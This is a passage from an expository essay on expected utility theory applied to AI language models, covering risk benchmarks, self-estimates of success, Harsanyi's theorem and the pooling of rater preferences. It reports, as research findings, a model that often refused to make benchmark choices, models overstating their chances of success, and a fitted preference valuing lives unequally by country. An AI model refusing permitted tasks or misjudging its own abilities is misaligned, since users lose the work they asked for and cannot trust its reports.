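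If the utilities of $0, $50 and $100 are 0, 0.6 and 1, lowering the chance of $100 by three percentage points and raising the chance of $50 by five leaves expected utility unchanged, whatever the starting chances. Lines of equally good gambles on such a map must therefore be straight and parallel. Under prospect theory, they fan out. Gemma's map resembled neither pattern. Zhu and colleagues compared the maps by eye and used only one version of prospect theory, so another version might fit better. But the model's behaviour at least shows that a chooser can depart from expected utility in a different way from people.

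More recent models come much closer to maximising expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) records how often six models chose a gamble over a sure amount. One of the six, GPT-4o mini, dates from July 2024, and the other five date from August 2025 or later.

| Model | Gamble has the higher expected value | Gamble has the lower expected value | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
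| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |

GPT-5 nano almost always chose the option with the higher expected value, and it usually took the safe option when the values were equal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about one favourable gamble in six and accepted one unfavourable gamble in nine. Caution could explain the refusals but not the acceptances, unless the model seeks risk when it faces losses, as people do in prospect theory.

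Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues found the same trend in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (November 2026). They asked models to choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, repeating the question 50 times for each amount. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 (April 2025), 9.29 for GPT-5.1 (November 2025) and 9.49 for GPT-5.6 (2026). Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as perfectly neutral towards risk, presumably because the sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that gambles when offered 9 tokens but accepts 10 switches at about 9.5.

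They also reworded the question in dozens of ways and changed the order and format of the options. When the 20% of rewordings with the most extreme results are excluded, none of these changes moved the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, all from 2026, by as much as 0.2 tokens. Claude Opus 5, also from 2026, was more cautious and much less stable. Showing it the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved its certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. Newer models were already on sale when the study appeared.

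Mikaelson and colleagues think the newer models give steadier answers because they calculate expected values. This would make them consistent, but not necessarily good at choosing for somebody else. GPT-5.6 treated most scenarios as arithmetic problems and took surprisingly little account of what the payoffs consisted of or whether a choice was legal. A model that maximises expected dollars satisfies all four axioms, but it is a poor agent for a user who needs her last dollar for food. The gambles in the study all had even odds, so they do not show what the models would do with a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

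### Estimates of success and decisions based on them

The researchers supplied the probabilities in these experiments, but an agent doing real work has to estimate them, including its own chance of completing a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied how models estimate that chance, from the Llama 3 family (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and GPT-5.1 (November 2025).

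Researchers first had each model estimate its chance of solving each of 1,140 programming problems, and separately had it attempt them. Every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most could still distinguish easier problems from harder ones better than chance, but a model can do this well and still be overconfident. For example, if it estimates a 90 per cent chance of success on problems it always solves and 80 per cent on problems it never solves, its estimates separate the two groups perfectly but are far too high for the second.

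In a second experiment, the models worked as contractors. Each contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. Each model went through 512 series of nine offers, and within a series it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. It could solve half the problems, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

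Suppose a model estimates its chance of success at 80 per cent when the true figure is 50. By that estimate the contract is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or 60 cents, so the model is right to accept. The contract's true expected value is zero, and the error lies entirely in the estimate. Barkan and colleagues found that this was the usual pattern. The models mostly accepted a contract when their stated chance of success was above some threshold and declined when it was below, but their stated chances were too high.

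The threshold also gives a utility curve. If a model with *w* dollars is indifferent at a stated chance *p*, then *p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) must equal *u*(*w*). Rearranging gives

$$u(w+1)-u(w)=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[u(w)-u(w-1)\big]$$

At a threshold of 60 per cent, the next dollar adds two thirds as much utility as the last one. The evidence for rational decisions is that the models kept to a threshold. Barkan and colleagues note that every model's curve rises with wealth, as a rational agent's should, but this is not a further test, because the equation gives a rising curve for any threshold between 0 and 100 per cent.

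The instructions were to maximise profit, which requires accepting a contract whenever the estimated chance of success exceeds 50 per cent. The models used a higher threshold, so by that standard their decisions were also somewhat faulty. This caution partly made up for their overconfidence. If a model estimates a 70 per cent chance of success on problems that it solves half the time, a threshold of 70 per cent is about right. The October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 remained overconfident but became more selective after failures. By the fifth offer it accepted about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profits stayed near zero.

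The models gave the estimate and the decision in the same line of text, which may have made the two more consistent than they would be in ordinary work. Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in this experiment so that a model could not solve the problem before estimating its chances of success. In a third experiment, with longer programming tasks, they allowed some models to reason. These models estimated their chances no better than the others, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

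### Whether models act on their preferences

Even a model with a consistent ranking and sound probabilities might not use them to decide what to do. Mazeika and colleagues took a first step towards testing this by asking models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the ranking is not just a product of the "A" or "B" format, but the models were still stating preferences rather than acting on them.

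Some of the stated preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve, like Bernoulli's, to GPT-4o's choices between numbers of lives saved in different countries. In the fitted curve, one life in Japan counted about as much as ten in the United States. Whether such a preference would affect the model's work matters a good deal.

Zhou and Ackerman tested this by using preferred outcomes as incentives. They asked their seven models to write essays, reports on technical failures and summaries of grant proposals, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The two versions of each prompt differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three other models, which could not see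 the promised outcome, compared the two entries in both orders and chose the better one by majority.

If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, entries written for a preferred outcome should usually have won. Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, they won 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger gaps in utility did not raise the win rate, nor did letting the models reason first on the essays.

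This would mean little if nothing could change the quality of the entries, so Zhou and Ackerman tried other changes to the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Share of wins | Combinations with a reliable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

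An entry written for a harmful cause won 40.5 per cent of the time against one written with no sponsor, so the models did not ignore the promised outcome. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models not to help, and that training may explain the poorer work.

The models were not already doing their best, since an appeal for effort improved their work. Yet even the prospect of saving a thousand lives did not make the entries better than when nothing was at stake. A model that was maximising those utilities, and took the promise seriously, should have tried harder. Finding the two versions equally good would not have been enough to show this, because a conscientious translator also works equally hard whichever charity benefits, and a maximiser for which effort had no downside would do its best for any outcome it valued at all.

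Despite this result, stated preferences may still affect what a model recommends, without affecting how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks.

A model's preferences may also depend on the situation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) compared models' results on 15 standard preference tests with their behaviour in three games where private gain conflicts with the common good, such as sharing a limited resource. The preferences models showed in the tests did not consistently predict how they played.

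Abels and colleagues then estimated utilities from the games themselves, allowing for players who look only one round ahead, repeat their last move or sometimes choose at random. A model of imperfect maximisation with so many kinds of error can fit almost any single set of choices, so predicting choices in a different game is a harder test. The utilities and error rates estimated in one game predicted play in the others with some success.

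## Combining the utilities of many people

Expected utility theory deals with one agent at a time, but a law, a hospital budget or a language model's answer affects many people. Bentham's method of choosing for them all is to add up their utilities. However, each person's utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so the sum depends on which units we use.

Suppose Clara's utilities for a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains are 3 and 1, while David's are 1 and 2. The sea has the higher total, 4 to 3. If we multiply David's utilities by ten, they represent his preferences just as well, but now the mountains have the higher total, 21 to 13. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares equating two people's utilities to equating an A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving.

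### Robbins on comparing satisfactions

In the early 1930s most English economists accepted that moving money from rich to poor raises total utility, as long as it does not reduce production, because an extra pound means less to somebody who has many. Lionel Robbins (1932) objected that diminishing marginal utility describes how a single person values successive pounds, so it cannot establish that a rich man's last pound means less to him than a poor man's last pound means to the poor man.

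Robbins wrote that if we disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, we can ask A or watch what A does. But he argued that these methods cannot settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. Each may claim to feel more than the other, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction. If somebody insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower one, we could not prove him wrong.

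Robbins was willing to treat everyone as having the same capacity for satisfaction, because he found the assumption convenient and thought societies that rejected it were unstable. But he denied that this equality was a scientific finding.

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that we all compare other people's utilities. For example, a parent with one painkiller left gives it to the child who seems to be in more pain. Robbins knew this, but thought that such judgements rest on convention. Harsanyi also distinguishes two kinds of comparison. To maximise the sum of utilities, we need to know who would gain more, while to help whoever is worst off, we need to know who has less utility to begin with.

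### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi derived a sum from three premises, none of which compares one person's satisfaction with another's:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries meet the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Society's preferences between the same lotteries also meet them.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too.

"Society" here means whoever chooses on everyone's behalf, such as a government. The theorem is that society's utility for any outcome is then a weighted sum of individuals' utilities, plus perhaps a constant.

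Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, and Bob's for a strawberry is *s*. Society's utility, *W*, is set at 1 when both get bananas and 0 when both get coconuts.

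Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. They are both indifferent, so society is too. Society maximises expected utility, so

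$$\tfrac12W(\text{apple, strawberry})+\tfrac12\times 0=\tfrac12W(\text{apple, coconut})+\tfrac12W(\text{coconut, strawberry})$$

Doubling both sides shows that society's utility for the pair is the sum of a part for Ann's apple and a part for Bob's strawberry. To find Ann's part, leave Bob with a coconut. Ann finds an apple exactly as good as a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise, and Bob gets a coconut either way. Society must therefore be indifferent too, so *W*(apple, coconut) is *a* times *W*(banana, coconut). The same reasoning works for Bob, and so

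$$W(\text{apple, strawberry})=w_A\,a+w_B\,s$$

where *w*_A is society's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and *w*_B its utility for the reverse.

The theorem does not determine the weights. The three premises allow a weight to be zero or negative, so a society that ignored Bob would satisfy them. If we also require society to prefer any lottery that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, every weight must be positive, but it can be any size. Harsanyi compared this to degrees of belief. A rational person must act as if she assigned a probability to every event, even without enough evidence to do so objectively. Similarly, a society that meets the premises must act as if it had compared people's utilities. Robbins could accept the proof and still say that the weights are a matter of convention.

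Harsanyi argued for equal weights on the grounds that a moral judgement is what a sympathetic person would prefer if she had an equal chance of being anyone. If she maximises expected utility, she will prefer a society where two people have utilities of 10 and 1 to a society where they have 3 and 2. The philosopher John Rawls, who used a similar thought experiment, argued that she would choose whichever society is best for its worst-off member, and so prefer 3 and 2.

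Following everybody's preferences is less attractive when people disagree about the facts. Two rivals may both want to fight a duel because each is 90 per cent sure of winning. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's objection that society should defer to people's tastes but not to their beliefs about the world.

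### Whether the sum measures welfare

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Its utilities summarise choices between lotteries, and Sen argued that nothing connects them to how well off people are. John Weymark added that using these numbers is arbitrary. If we represented the same preferences by the squares of the expected utilities, society's utility would no longer be a plain sum.

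Ben values every euro equally but dislikes risk. His utility is 0 for nothing, ½ for 25 euros and 1 for 100. Suppose he has a twin with the same tastes, and we can either give each of them 25 euros or give one of them 100 and the other nothing. Their utilities add up to 1 in both cases. But if their welfare rises in proportion to their money, giving 100 euros to one twin produces twice as much welfare as giving each twin 25.

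Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by imagining an observer who already ranks sure outcomes by adding up welfare, as Bentham did. They prove that if she can extend her ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions, the welfare figures she adds must be von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

The twins show why. If a coin toss decides which twin gets the 100 euros, each has an even chance of it, which he finds exactly as good as 25 euros for certain. The toss must therefore be exactly as good for society as giving them 25 euros each. If it does not matter which twin gets the 100 euros, the independence axiom implies that the toss is also as good as giving the money to one of them. So anyone who thinks 100 euros for one twin is better than 25 for each has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises. This is a good reply to someone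 who accepts the premises, but Sen's followers can answer that society need not share Ben's dislike of risk.

Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before the 1940s words such as "well-being" probably had no exact scale. Similarly, one box can clearly be larger than another, but "twice as large" is ambiguous because doubling the length of each side multiplies the volume by eight. On this view, Harsanyi gave utilitarians a precise quantity to add up where they had none. But other scales are possible. Health economists, for example, ask people how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, and the answers may not match people's choices between gambles.

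Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the theorem connects attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality even if Sen is right. Suppose we can measure well-being, and people should be cautious about risking it, so that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Society should then prefer two people with 5 units of well-being each, for a total utility of 4.47, to one person with 10 and another with none, for a total of 3.16. If people should be neutral about risks to their well-being, society should be indifferent between the two outcomes.

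### Tossing a coin for a kidney

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that society's preferences satisfy independence. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) gives a version of his objection in which a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin. But if giving the kidney to either patient would be equally good, independence implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving it to one of them outright.

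Diamond's view seems to imply that the hospital should never stop tossing the coin. If a toss is better than giving the kidney to the first patient, another toss should still be better after she has won the first. Harsanyi also asked in 1975 why a bureaucrat's lottery would be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature", which had already decided who fell ill.

In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) answer that the hospital should take account of the chances patients have already had. They replace Harsanyi's sum with formulas that give a higher score to more equal chances, such as the product of the patients' expected utilities. If each patient has a utility of 2 with the kidney and 1 without it, giving it to the first patient scores 2 × 1 = 2, while a toss scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Tossing a second time if the first patient wins would leave her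 with only a one-in-four chance, and would score 1.25 × 1.75, or about 2.19. So the hospital should toss once and keep to the result. Epstein and Segal likewise argue that if nature's lottery has already given people equal chances, another toss may add nothing.

This argument applies Machina's defence of Allais's choices to a hospital. It is more convincing here because a patient who loses out can reasonably care that she had a fair chance.

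The philosopher John Broome keeps the independence axiom by describing the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw is then a different outcome from being passed over and may be a better one. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but warn that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether we can do so without contradiction.

They also consider whether the patients' own attitudes to risk could favour the toss. If each patient valued a 50% chance of the kidney at 0.6 of a kidney, the toss would be worth 1.2 in total, while giving the kidney to one of them outright would be worth only 1. But people who follow Buchak's rule are usually cautious. With the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance is worth only a quarter of a kidney to each patient, so the toss would be worth 0.5 in total, less than the outright gift.

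Lotteries also keep whoever is in charge from favouring some people over others. After a shipwreck in 1841, a sailor named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because no other method guards against partiality. Even someone who accepts Harsanyi's sum can favour a lottery for this reason, if she does not trust whoever would otherwise choose.

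### Pooling the judgements of many raters

Developers who train a language model on many people's judgements face Harsanyi's problem with less information. Raters report only which of two answers they prefer, and developers usually fit a single reward to all the reports with the logistic formula.

Suppose that 60 people in 100 slightly prefer answer A, with a utility gap of 1, and 40 strongly prefer B, with a gap of 3. Suppose too that we have somehow put their utilities on a common scale. Choosing A gives the majority 60 units in total, while choosing B gives the minority 120, so the sum favours B. But if each person simply reports a preference, A wins by 60 votes to 40, and its fitted reward is higher by

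$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$$

The fitted gap would be the same if the minority's utility gap were 0.1 or 300.

Simple pooling is more defensible than this suggests. The gap of 3 depends on the comparison that Robbins thought nobody could test. If we instead set everyone's gap to 1, adding up the utilities gives the same result as counting votes. Asking people how strongly they feel would also give them a reason to exaggerate, whereas with only two answers nobody gains by voting against her own preference.

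Votes can also carry some information about the strength of preferences, because people who care less may answer less consistently. If each rater's own answers follow the logistic formula, members of the majority choose A 73 per cent of the time, and members of the minority choose B 95 per cent of the time. A then gets 46 per cent of the votes, so the fitted reward favours B, as the sum of utilities does.

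Votes do not always favour the answer with the highest total utility, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100 per cent of the time, however strongly they prefer it. If 70 people prefer A by 2 units of utility and 30 prefer B by 10, the logistic formula gives A 62 per cent of the votes, although the sum favours B by 300 to 140. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that even when raters follow this formula, their choices do not contain enough information to guarantee the highest average utility. It also proves that some simple voting rules can fall short only by a limited amount, which depends on how noisy the choices are. Without the logistic assumption, no fixed limit is possible when utilities can take any values.

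### Voting rules, separate groups and agreed norms

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that when there are more than two answers, rewards fitted to raters' pooled preferences rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by how often raters prefer it to the others.

Majority preferences can be circular even if every person's preferences are transitive. Suppose a third of the raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. By symmetry, all three fitted rewards are equal, so they don't reflect these majorities. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) calls the failure to capture such preferences a critical limitation of the usual method.

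One alternative, Nash learning, treats training as a game between two models, each rewarded for giving the answer that more people prefer. In the example with circular majorities, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time, and no other policy is preferred to that one more than half the time. But in the example with 60 and 40 people, Nash learning always gives A, because it ignores how strongly people feel.

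*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes representing groups in proportion to their size. Developers could also model each group separately and give its members the answer they prefer. The table compares these policies in the example, where everyone's less preferred answer has a utility of 0.

| What the model does | Average for the 60 | Average for the 40 | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
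| Always gives B | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Gives A 60% of the time and B 40% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| Gives each person her preferred answer | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |

Like Diamond's coin, proportional answers give each group a chance, but the average is lower than if everyone got B. Separate answers do best on every measure if the model can tell which group each person belongs to. They work well for the tone of a letter, but they cannot settle whether a model should explain how to make a poison, because that answer affects people besides the one who asked.

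Some critics object to using preferences at all. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. It selects these papers from those citing four well-known works, at least three of which are about training on human preferences, so the sample probably overstates how common this is. It also notes that developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of people, which leaves fewer human judgements to combine.

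Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the pooled preferences of humanity with norms for each role an AI system plays, negotiated by the people it affects. Raters would then judge whether an answer meets an agreed standard. Someone might dislike a blunt answer about her drinking but still agree that a medical assistant should give it. People who want different answers may find it easier to agree on such standards. When they disagree about the standards too, they still need a way to decide, and in a vote a majority with mild views can again defeat a minority with strong ones.
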